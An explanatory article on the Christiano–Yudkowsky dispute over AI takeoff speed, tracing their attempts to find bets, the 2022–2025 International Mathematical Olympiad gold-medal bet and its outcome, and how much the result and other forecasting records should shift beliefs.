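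Bets were also hard to find because Yudkowsky spread his probability widely. When a commenter suggested betting on something he considered much more likely than not, he said it was hard to find anything about the next five years that he put above 75%, apart from obvious certainties. For example, he thought he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, stagnated for five years, or if the technology took a massive leap in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected its value to rise smoothly, roughly doubling each year after a quick start. Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted them to bet on whether a single number would turn out higher or lower than a set value, since he doubted that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex failed to make money.

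Someone with such a wide spread loses a little each time nothing unusual happens and gains more when something does. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that if progress is jerky even before the end, Christiano will gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky will win back more once every year or two. A handful of bets over a year or two is therefore a poor test, because Christiano would most likely come out slightly ahead even if Yudkowsky is right.

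Christiano usually judged how important an AI system was by how much money it made. Yudkowsky rejected this measure because he thought regulation would keep AI's abilities from turning into revenue. On 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations. Yudkowsky considered it almost worthless in the actual economy, though valuable to anyone allowed to build a new city around such cars. Competition could also make revenue understate progress. If several companies sell equally good coding tools, they may earn much less than the tools are worth, and their income may barely rise when the tools improve.

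Christiano thought AI would have plenty of room to earn money through factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and data centers, since it was improbable that the whole world would refuse to build them. Still, he said the main thing he learned from the first talk was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if they could come out of nowhere with one that ends the world. This removed many of the easiest bets, because a sudden leap in an AI company's revenue would still have surprised Christiano, but its absence was no longer evidence against Yudkowsky.

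The events they disagreed about most would also come too late to be useful for betting. When Christiano proposed betting on a year of 10% growth in the world economy, he acknowledged that "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky hoped for slightly earlier signs, but he thought some might appear only six months before the end.

Many of Christiano's predictions had no deadline. Yudkowsky named some developments that would persuade him Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano did not claim that these would happen soon, so Yudkowsky could lose a bet if they happened but could not win one if they hadn't happened by a particular year. AI companies in 2021 were also far from profitable, so the parts of Christiano's view that depended on large profits did not yet apply.

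### Who owed whom a prediction?

Christiano thought Yudkowsky should pick the topic, because Yudkowsky had accused the other side of being caught unprepared. Christiano offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology. He added that if Yudkowsky had made him the same offer, he would have picked a topic and they would already have a bet.

Yudkowsky replied that if Christiano thought the future was more predictable than most people believed, he could write down what he expected over the next five years, without Yudkowsky's involvement, and take the credit when it happened. Yudkowsky cited Dario Amodei, who had said in advance that making language models larger would keep working. Yudkowsky said it was not enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him.

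Christiano did not see how forecasts from one side would settle anything. His own predictions all felt boring to him, and if he listed twenty unlikely events and two of them happened, readers would still need to know what Yudkowsky had expected. He wanted Yudkowsky to name crazy events and give them, say, a 20% chance where Christiano would give 5%. If five such events all failed to happen, Christiano could claim some credit. With those probabilities, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.4 in his favor, or about 1.25 bits.

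Yudkowsky claimed that Christiano, too, was in at least "a little tiny bit of debt" to him, because Yudkowsky had listed events that would count in favor of Christiano's view. He thought Christiano should name some events that would make Christiano worry he was living in Yudkowsky's world, even if Christiano's own view did not rule them out.

In talks with colleagues the same day, Christiano described outcomes that would count in favor of Yudkowsky's view. One was AI becoming able to run a fully automated factory that builds factories, with hardly anyone using it. Another was an AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. A third was a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what the company had spent on research. He would also expect Yudkowsky's view to gain support if enlarging the models stopped working and then a clever idea made crazy things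 happen.

Christiano was right to ask for a case named in advance, with a probability. He could have built a record by himself, as Yudkowsky correctly said, but it would not have shown how his predictions compared with Yudkowsky's. The tone of the quarrel didn't help. Christiano later wrote that it had been particularly bad of him to claim the high ground if making bets was not worth the time, and he said Yudkowsky's harsh reading of his essay had frustrated him.

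### Working back from the end

Yudkowsky suggested starting from their different pictures of the final years and looking for earlier events that fit one picture better than the other. He proposed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought such a proof could easily come before AI had much effect on the economy. If Christiano thought that hard mathematics and valuable work needed roughly the same abilities, a proof without rapid economic growth should surprise him.

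Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 90%, and a gap that large would have made an excellent bet. But Yudkowsky was confident only that the growth would not come. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AI developed slowly and 40% if everything happened within five years. At those odds, a proof that came before the growth would be at most about one bit of evidence for his view. Christiano then said that such a proof would not surprise him much, because he did not know where formal mathematics belonged among the useful things AI could do, and they took the bet no further.

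They made more progress when they discussed the transformer. Yudkowsky expected more innovations of that size and Christiano did not, which Yudkowsky called a very promising point of difference. They considered an imaginary case in which DeepMind releases a superb translation program in 2023 and shows that it matches the previous best system with a twelfth of the computing. Christiano said that a clean comparison of this kind would surprise him. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish one for an expensive model, because a company with a better method normally uses it to get better results and has no reason to spend a fortune finding out how far the old method could have gone.

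### Many small bets at once

Christiano also suggested combining many unlikely events. He reasoned that if he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each a 12% chance, then seeing none of them happen would favor his view over Yudkowsky's by a factor of two. The table shows the calculation, which assumes that the events are independent.

| Events that happen | Chance at 4% each | Chance at 12% each | Likelihood ratio |
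|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 4% | 19% | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |

If a single event does not happen, the likelihood ratio is only 0.96/0.88, or 1.09, in Christiano's favor. If none of eight events happens, the combined ratio is 2.0. If one happens and seven don't, the ratio is 3 × (0.88/0.96)^7, or 1.63, in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano had estimated about 1.5.

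A batch of eight events gives both sides a realistic chance of gaining something. Even by Christiano's probabilities, there is a better than one in four chance that at least one will happen. But the evidence builds up slowly. If his probabilities are right, he gains an average of 0.06 bits of evidence per event, or a little under half a bit for all eight. He would need well over a hundred such events before he could expect odds of a hundred to one in his favor.

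The events must also be unrelated, which is hard to arrange when they all concern AI. One powerful new method could bring about several at once. In that case, eight events without a surprise may be little more informative than one, and several surprises may amount to only one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed asking about jumps directly by choosing ten quantities and counting how many have a year with four times as much change as any earlier year. Christiano suggested similar questions, such as what share of AI's economic value comes from applications whose value has more than doubled in the past year, or which of two abilities AI will acquire first. These questions suit the dispute better than a forecast about one product because they measure how often trends break. Someone still has to choose the quantities, and Christiano and Yudkowsky both have to give numbers.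 Christiano thought they usually got stuck because Yudkowsky had not given a probability distribution, and seldom because their distributions matched.

He also wanted to let informed readers point out missing facts before the forecasts became final, because he feared that otherwise the winner would be whoever knew more about, say, the translation business. The precaution is sensible, but it will often bring the two forecasts closer together and leave less to bet on.

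### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on the end of the world by having the one who expects to survive pay upfront. The one who expects doom pays back a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's $1,000 bet on AGI and a bet between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn work the same way, with the person who expects AGI or doom paid first.

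Such a bet is also a loan. Doubling $100 over thirteen years means paying about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow elsewhere at no interest above inflation, he would need to think doom at least 50% likely for the bet to be worth taking. If he would otherwise pay 3% above inflation, the threshold falls to about 27%, and at 5.5% he would break even without expecting doom at all. We can therefore infer a probability from the terms only if we know how much each person values having money sooner. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay, perhaps after many years in which the borrower saw no point in saving.

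Taking such a bet does show that a person is willing to lose money if the world carries on. But these bets are mostly about when AI will arrive or whether it will kill everyone. If a takeoff began in 2026 and killed everyone in 2029, Caplan's bet would be settled the same way whether the takeoff was gradual or sudden. To test the speed of takeoff, Christiano could have paid Yudkowsky in advance and asked for more back if world output ever grew by 10% in a year. Yudkowsky could then have spent the money before any catastrophe. But both men cared less about money than about getting readers to take their judgement more seriously, and readers can't sensibly give a forecaster credit in advance for being right.

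### What remained

The search for a bet ended in the second half of November, in the comments under the first published transcript. Christiano mentioned that he expected theorem-proving programs to become a useful sign of what large models could do. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about such programs, at least as impressive demonstrations that made no money. He said he would not be at all surprised if AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano would have been very surprised, and, unusually, both of them gave numbers.

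Yudkowsky then said that huge growth in the world economy would be a sign that Christiano was right, and that an early Olympiad gold would be a sign that he himself was. He called this a "pretty bare portfolio", but it had at least one item for each side. The growth could come decades later or never, while the Olympiad forecasts would come due at the end of 2025.

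## How was the Mathematical Olympiad bet made, and how did it come out?

Yudkowsky won the Olympiad bet. He had given AI a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano had given it 8%. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on any of the exam papers from 2022 to 2025, and no AI did.

### The contest and its medals

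The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of six. On each of two days, the contestants work alone for four and a half hours on three problems, and they must write full proofs. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Problems 1 and 4 are normally the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

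The six problems are worth seven points each, for a total of 42. About half the contestants receive a medal and about 8% receive gold, according to Google DeepMind's account of its 2025 entry (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The medal cutoffs change from year to year, and gold required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

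Four complete solutions earn 28 points and five earn 35. A program that gets no partial credit can win gold with four problems if the cutoff is 28 or lower, but needs five if the cutoff is 29. Christiano's forecast came to depend largely on how often four solutions would be enough for gold.

### How the odds formed

In November 2021, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI would win gold in 2024, and he imagined this following a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023. The existing algorithms looked odd to him. He thought the field might need one good idea, as computer Go had needed one before AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

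Christiano replied that he put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%. He agreed that theorem proving had received little money and that a lot of easy progress was available, but he did not expect that progress to be enough for a gold. After a little more thought he raised his estimate for 2024 to perhaps 2% and put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%.

A commenter mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold at the Olympiad, about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky found 8% absurdly low and said his own probability was at least 16%, though he had not looked at any data. He then noticed that the challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. He did not want to forecast that, so he claimed only that the technical capability would exist by the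 end of 2025. Christiano did not care about the open-source condition either.

The size of the gap made Yudkowsky nervous. He said hearing Christiano's 1% had probably shifted his considered view towards it, but he kept his first number because the point was to compare what each of them had thought before hearing the other.

He also asked how far ahead Christiano could reliably rule anything out. In his experience, sceptics of AI say that something will not happen within five or ten years and are still saying it two years before it happens. He thought two years was about the limit, except in very clear cases. Christiano answered that it depends on how long and robust the trend is, and that theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. He expected to become less confident as AI's results got closer to the IMO. The gold came three years and eight months after this exchange.

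Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, assumed from memory that gold usually took five problems out of six. He guessed that simple automation could already solve 5–10% of IMO problems, and that modest progress in deep learning and a fairly serious effort might bring this to 20–40%. Bronze usually takes three problems, so he would not have been surprised by a bronze. When Cotra suggested he make this clear, he said his 4% was for gold only.

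Then he went through the ten papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem prover attempting each one. He found that four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He thought the machine would probably miss gold in 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2020. Gold looked tough but possible in 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and he could imagine it fairly easily in 2011 and 2015. Developers with promising early results could also try again every year until they got an easy paper. He raised his forecast from 4% to 8%, and said he felt bad about the 4% and deserved to lose some points whatever happened.

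Christiano revised his numbers within days, without any new result in AI, so the first ones mostly reflected a poor memory of the exam. In 2025 he called this a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. Yudkowsky had also picked the question on which they differed most, which made it more likely that Christiano's estimate was bad. Christiano suspected that wanting to stay consistent with his first answer had kept his final figure too low.

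### The terms of February 2022

OpenAI announced in early 2022 that it had built a theorem prover that could solve many problems from American school competitions and two from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano used the occasion to publish the bet's final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the Grand Challenge. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

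The stake was credit, not money:

- If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, and Yudkowsky would gain one bit.
- If none did, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit.

Nobody would win the bet if an AI earned a silver or bronze. Christiano thought that result much more likely than a gold, at perhaps 20%, and Yudkowsky had not given a probability for it.

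Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit if an AI won, and invited him to name a higher probability in advance. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits instead of 0.13 if none did. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. By his own estimate, his expected gain was only about 0.05 bits, so neither man had much at stake.

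### The hardest-problem forecast

Christiano was most confident that the hardest IMO problems would be very hard for machines, especially problems that need an idea invented for that problem. Students who can solve those usually win gold, so at first he had treated solving them and winning gold as much the same achievement. He saw from the old papers that a machine might win gold without solving any really hard problem. So he added a second forecast, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem on any of the four papers under the same conditions.

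He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but he thought it better to commit to a rule. The rule picks problem 6, except that it picks problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. The exceptions are there because a program can turn most geometry problems into equations and solve them by routine calculation, whereas a hard combinatorics problem often can't be solved that way.

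One reader objected that the people who set the IMO have no reason to make problems hard for machines. Problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that a program with the right routine could prove in one line, and the rule would have picked it if problem 6 had been geometry. Christiano admitted that this could be a big issue. He estimated a 10% chance that at least one of the four hardest problems would be an inequality of this type, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. If somebody makes that effort, this type of problem alone gives a 5% chance of success, which is more than the 4% he had forecast. He kept his forecast and said people could mark him down if an AI succeeded this way.

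A jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, thought the forecasts should have made gold far more than twice as likely as solving the hardest problem. Juries will accept a problem that can be solved by long mechanical calculation if it would take a good student more than a few hours, but a computer can do such a calculation easily. Programs could probably already solve most IMO geometry problems once somebody had translated the text into algebra, and a program would score 14 points on an exam with two of them. For gold, it would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem, which the jury member thought more likely than not to be within AI's reach by 2024, and one or two medium problems in algebra or number theory.

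The jury member gave the 2015 exam as an example. Its five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers, and a functional equation (one whose unknown is a function). A specialised program might score 35 points on these and have no hope of solving problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

Christiano found this plausible. He agreed that solving the hardest problem was much harder than winning gold, but he thought that in most years such a program would still fail to solve some problems. The bet did not require a general problem-solving model. The jury member had conceded that the two probabilities could have been closer if it had, because nobody could then have built in a special solver for each type of problem.

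### 2024: one point short

No AI reached even silver standard in 2022 or 2023. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). At the contest itself, 58 of 609 students won gold.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, and AlphaProof handled the rest by searching for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof had trained for weeks on millions of problems. During the contest it kept training on variations it generated of the contest problems, until it found a full proof.

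People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved problem 4 in 19 seconds, but the other solutions took up to three days, so the systems would have exceeded the bet's time limit even if they had scored another point. Two mathematicians from outside the company graded the proofs: Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems.

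Some readers suspected that the translators had given AlphaProof too much help. Part of problem 6 was to find a number, and the published Lean version already contained it. Gowers explained that AlphaProof had found the number itself by generating several hundred guesses, ruling out many with simple counterexamples, and then working on a short list.

The research group Epoch AI reports in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6. Only five students solved problem 6. AlphaProof's success on it did not lose Christiano his second forecast, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The second exception therefore applied, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof did not solve it. The two problems that Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve, 3 and 5, were the two combinatorics problems on the exam.

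Judging by the students' results, problem 6 was the hardest in 2024, so Christiano's forecast survived that year only because of an exception he had written two years earlier. The exception was reasonable, since he had meant to pick out the problems that are hard for machines, and it did. He later said that the 2024 result was a pretty good match for the kinds of problem he had thought an AI might solve. He thought that being able to solve those kinds would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

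### What would count as a gold

By 2025 many people were betting on the outcome at Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. Its question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Some traders thought a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Others pointed out that the AI had to exist before the contest, since a model trained later might have seen the problems and their solutions. Christiano said he would judge only on the 2025 IMO.

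He then set out detailed rules for conceding or claiming victory.

| Issue | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|
| Form of proof | Formal or ordinary language. The system may draft many proofs in ordinary language but must submit one. |
| Marks | Only complete solutions count. |
| Graders | A company may grade its own entry if the result looks defensible. |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. |
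| Translation | People may put a problem into formal language, but not in a way that would help a human contestant or give away an answer. |
| Date | The software, the computers and the choice of settings must all be in place before 15 July 2025. |
| Repeated attempts | A company may not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. |

He was strict about time. If a company would not reveal how long its system had run, and the system seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume it had gone over the time limit. He was more relaxed about grading, because he did not want to quibble over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would trust it not to have adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there were clear signs that it had.

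The rules left unclear whether companies could attempt the 2025 paper at any time until the end of the year. If they could, Christiano would have raised his probability from 8% to about 10%. He asked Yudkowsky which version he meant. Christiano would not have been happy with a claim of victory based on a late attempt, but would not have thought it crazy. The question stopped mattering when the results came within days of the contest.

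### 2025: gold without problem 6

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. The model had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in ordinary language, in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

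Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Its entry was an advanced version of its Gemini model with Deep Think, a mode that explores several solutions at once and combines them. It too worked within the time limit and entirely in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems as in 2024. The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they used for students, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. They checked only the solutions, not the system behind them. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that the team had given Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO.

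OpenAI had not taken part in the official grading. Its researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had invited the company to a formal version of the contest that used Lean, and OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Christiano's rules allowed a company to grade itself, and OpenAI published the proofs for others to check. The bet also required only one successful system, and the IMO had graded Google DeepMind's.

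Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions, gives hints, lets the team work together, or submits only the best of six attempts. Students who might not win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. The leader could also withdraw quietly if nobody found a good solution, so the public would hear only about successes. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results from any company that had not disclosed its methods before the contest.

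Christiano's rules dealt with some of these worries by forbidding extra time, helpful rewriting and picking the best of many full attempts. But they allowed one system to follow many lines of reasoning at once, which is rather like letting the team work together, and they did not mention hints. Failed attempts by other companies made no difference, because the bet was on whether any AI could do it. Tao's warning therefore matters more for ranking AI systems against students, or against one another, than for deciding who won the bet.

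Christiano accepted the result. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the Manifold question resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". By the agreed scoring, Yudkowsky gained one bit.

Problem 6 in 2025 was a hard combinatorics problem, so it was also the hardest by Christiano's rule. OpenAI's model produced no solution, and Wei said the model had recognised that it did not have a correct one. Gemini did not solve it either, so the second forecast held for all four years. Christiano got no credit against Yudkowsky for this forecast because Yudkowsky had never given a number for it.

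Christiano had expected that if he lost, it would probably be to a traditional theorem prover on an easy paper, in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Instead, he lost to language models that wrote in ordinary prose and needed five complete solutions for gold. He had been right about hard combinatorics. His own figures gave a 4% to 8% chance of what happened, a gold without the hardest problem. The jury member had argued for a much wider gap between winning gold and solving the hardest problem, and the result fits that view better.

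The particular mix of problems on the exam helped both forecasts come out as they did. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI compared the problems with what AI could already do. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems had solved before, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. An exam with a more even spread of difficulty could have changed either result.

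### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

Another Olympiad bet, made in early 2023, did involve money. Michael Vassar bet $500 at even odds that no AI would win IMO gold by 2026. His opponent therefore thought it more likely than not that one would, whereas Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% just over a year earlier.

As on Metaculus, the AI had to reach gold standard on the most recent IMO paper, so that developers could not train it on published solutions. It did not have to be open source. One commenter also wanted to exclude any AI that had trained on problems from earlier contests, and put the chance of gold at 30–35% under that rule. Vassar's opponent thought such training was fair, since human contestants practise on old papers too.

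After Google DeepMind's silver in 2024, Vassar's opponent thought the bet had very likely been won, and the July 2025 results met its terms. Nobody can calculate how many bits of credit the winner deserves, because neither man's exact probability is known.

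## How much should the Olympiad result change anyone's mind?

Taken at face value, the one bit Yudkowsky gained from the July 2025 gold means that a reader who trusted him and Christiano equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and a reader who favoured Christiano by nine to one should now favour him by four and a half to one.

These figures compare two forecasts about an exam, and such forecasts are only loosely connected to a view of how AI will transform the world. The gold medal is fairly good evidence that AI was improving at mathematics faster than most people expected, but much weaker evidence that takeoff will be sudden.

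### Is one bit too much?

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano at first suggested that anyone who gave the two forecasters equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. A commenter thought this was far too strong and would have changed the weights by a factor of 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 without one. At 1.05, it would take about fourteen such wins to equal Christiano's doubling. The commenter would also have given more credit for a gold in 2022 than in 2025, the last year that counted. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote.

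He gave two reasons for caution. Readers already have other evidence about both men, and that evidence is not independent of this result. The bet also compared the views each man held after a few hours of thought, but readers want to know whose model of AI is right.

The way Christiano's estimate changed supports the second reason. At his first estimate of 4%, a gold medal would have been two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano then read old exam papers and doubled his estimate to 8%, which cut the evidence to one bit, although he learned nothing from the papers about how AI develops. If he had doubled it again, he would have matched Yudkowsky's 16%, and the medal would have favored neither view.

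Someone could think a gold fairly likely without holding the sudden view. One commenter on the bet took Yudkowsky's side, probably for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Another said 30%, on intuition. Soon after Manifold's play-money question opened, the market probability was 58%, until a trader bet it down to 40%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him, but he was uneasy and would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the unusual opinion. If plenty of people who expect a gradual takeoff would also have said 16% or more, then the gold mainly counts against Christiano's judgement of Olympiad problems.

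### The changes Christiano announced in advance

Christiano also wrote in February 2022 how a gold would change his own beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

These numbers imply forecasts that he did not state. He gave gold an 8% chance overall. If a gold would make sudden takeoff 50% likely, then half of that 8%, or four percentage points, comes from futures with a sudden takeoff. Those futures have a total probability of 30%, so the chance of gold within them is 4/30, or about 13%. The other four points come from futures with a gradual takeoff, which have a total probability of 70%, so the chance of gold within them is 4/70, or about 6%. The same method works for transformative AI.

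| | Sudden takeoff | Transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 30% | 25% |
| Probability after a gold | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of gold if true | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Chance of gold if false | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a gold | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Probability after no gold | 28% | 24% |

Christiano did not mention the last row, but it follows from the others. Anyone who would raise a probability after a surprising event has to lower it a little if the event does not happen. After four contests without a gold, his probability of sudden takeoff should have fallen from 30% to about 28%.

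His reason for the larger change was that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and "sociological facts" limit takeoff more than a slow march of smooth scaling does. He presumably meant that if a determined team can produce a big advance when it decides to try, a burst of effort could make AI's abilities jump, rather than rise only as fast as the models grow. He would also have taken a gold as a sign that his error bars were too narrow in general, which would support Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict.

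The actual gold-medal result fits this reasoning badly. Alexander Wei credited OpenAI's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good attempts) and to more computing power while the model worked on a problem, rather than to a narrow method built for the task. AI developers were already scaling up reinforcement learning across their models, as Epoch AI noted just before the contest. A team that built a special solver for each type of problem would have been closer to what Christiano had in mind.

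He had also said that he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, both of which turned out to be true.

Christiano confirmed that he had lost, but he does not appear to have published new probabilities since July 2025, so nobody else can tell whether he made the changes he announced. Yudkowsky does not appear to have said publicly what he thinks his win shows.

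### What the bet could not test

Christiano called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He listed several parts of the dispute on which he thought it had little bearing:

- Extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- Smooth progress in crowded fields, because investment in theorem proving had been low.
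- Heavy investment in economically important areas before transformative AI, because theorem proving has little economic impact.
- Deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems.

He published this list more than three years before he lost, so it doesn't look like an excuse. It covers most of what he relies on when he argues for a gradual takeoff, which makes it hard to reconcile with a move from 30% to 50%. That move implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and not much remains to justify it if a gold has little to do with trends, crowded fields or investment. The list seems a better guide than the number, which he introduced with "maybe".

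Olympiad mathematics had become a more crowded field by 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Harmonic, whose system writes formal proofs, all solved the same five problems, according to Epoch AI. Christiano's rule is that nobody should leap far ahead in a crowded field, and nobody did. But this supports him only slightly, because the sixth problem was so hard that systems of quite different ability could have got the same score.

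### Other forecasters did worse

Christiano was not especially pessimistic by the standards of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, made up of subject experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the time it did, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

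Christiano's forecast therefore gave gold about 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters' did, so the result is 1.8 bits of evidence for his forecast over theirs. That is more than the evidence it provides for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's. The comparison is rough, since the tournament's question and the bet may have differed in their details, but a reader who penalises Christiano for 8% should penalise the superforecasters a good deal more.

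The tournament's participants also underestimated AI on three written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these and the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%. But the same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

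The mathematics test, MATH, consists of contest problems with short answers, so a computer can mark it. In August 2021 the best model scored 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, had paid forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four summers.

| Date | Forecast from 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 70% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 95% (in January) |

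Steinhardt had found the forecast of 52% surprisingly high, but a Google model came within two points of it three years early. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the 2023 score, and the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) gives the last one. Wei, who was Steinhardt's doctoral student in 2021, predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everybody else was too optimistic. In July 2025, he announced OpenAI's gold-medal result at the Olympiad.

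People did learn from the first miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt made a new forecast for the following summer, and the actual score was slightly below the middle of his range. Metaculus users did about as well. The tournament's superforecasters had been slower to adjust. In their first round they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, because they had overlooked Google's result.

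AI later outpaced forecasts about harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 model reached 24% in December 2024, which already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months AI had proved dozens of theorems. The author decided that the prediction had failed, though on a closer look the case was less clear-cut than it first seemed.

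For five years, people with very different opinions about takeoff have underestimated AI at mathematics. Yudkowsky himself put the odds against a gold medal at about five to one. These errors are good evidence that AI improved at mathematics faster than informed people expected. They give little reason to favor the gradual view or the sudden one, because people on both sides made them.

Yudkowsky's better forecast on the Olympiad also shouldn't make anyone trust him more on the end of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their beliefs about long-term risks to humanity and found correlations close to zero. The test was limited because only 38 of the 172 questions had come due, and on many of them the best guess was that little would change. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend,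 did better than individual forecasters. But one question about an exam must be even weaker evidence of whose long-term views to believe than that whole set of questions.

### How surprising was the gold when it came?

Much of the change Christiano announced should have come in the years before the contest, which included Google DeepMind's near miss in 2024. A few days beforehand, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. Christiano had said he would put the chance of sudden takeoff at 50% if an AI won gold and 28% if not. Someone who accepted those numbers and the market price should already have raised their own estimate to about 38% (0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 28%).

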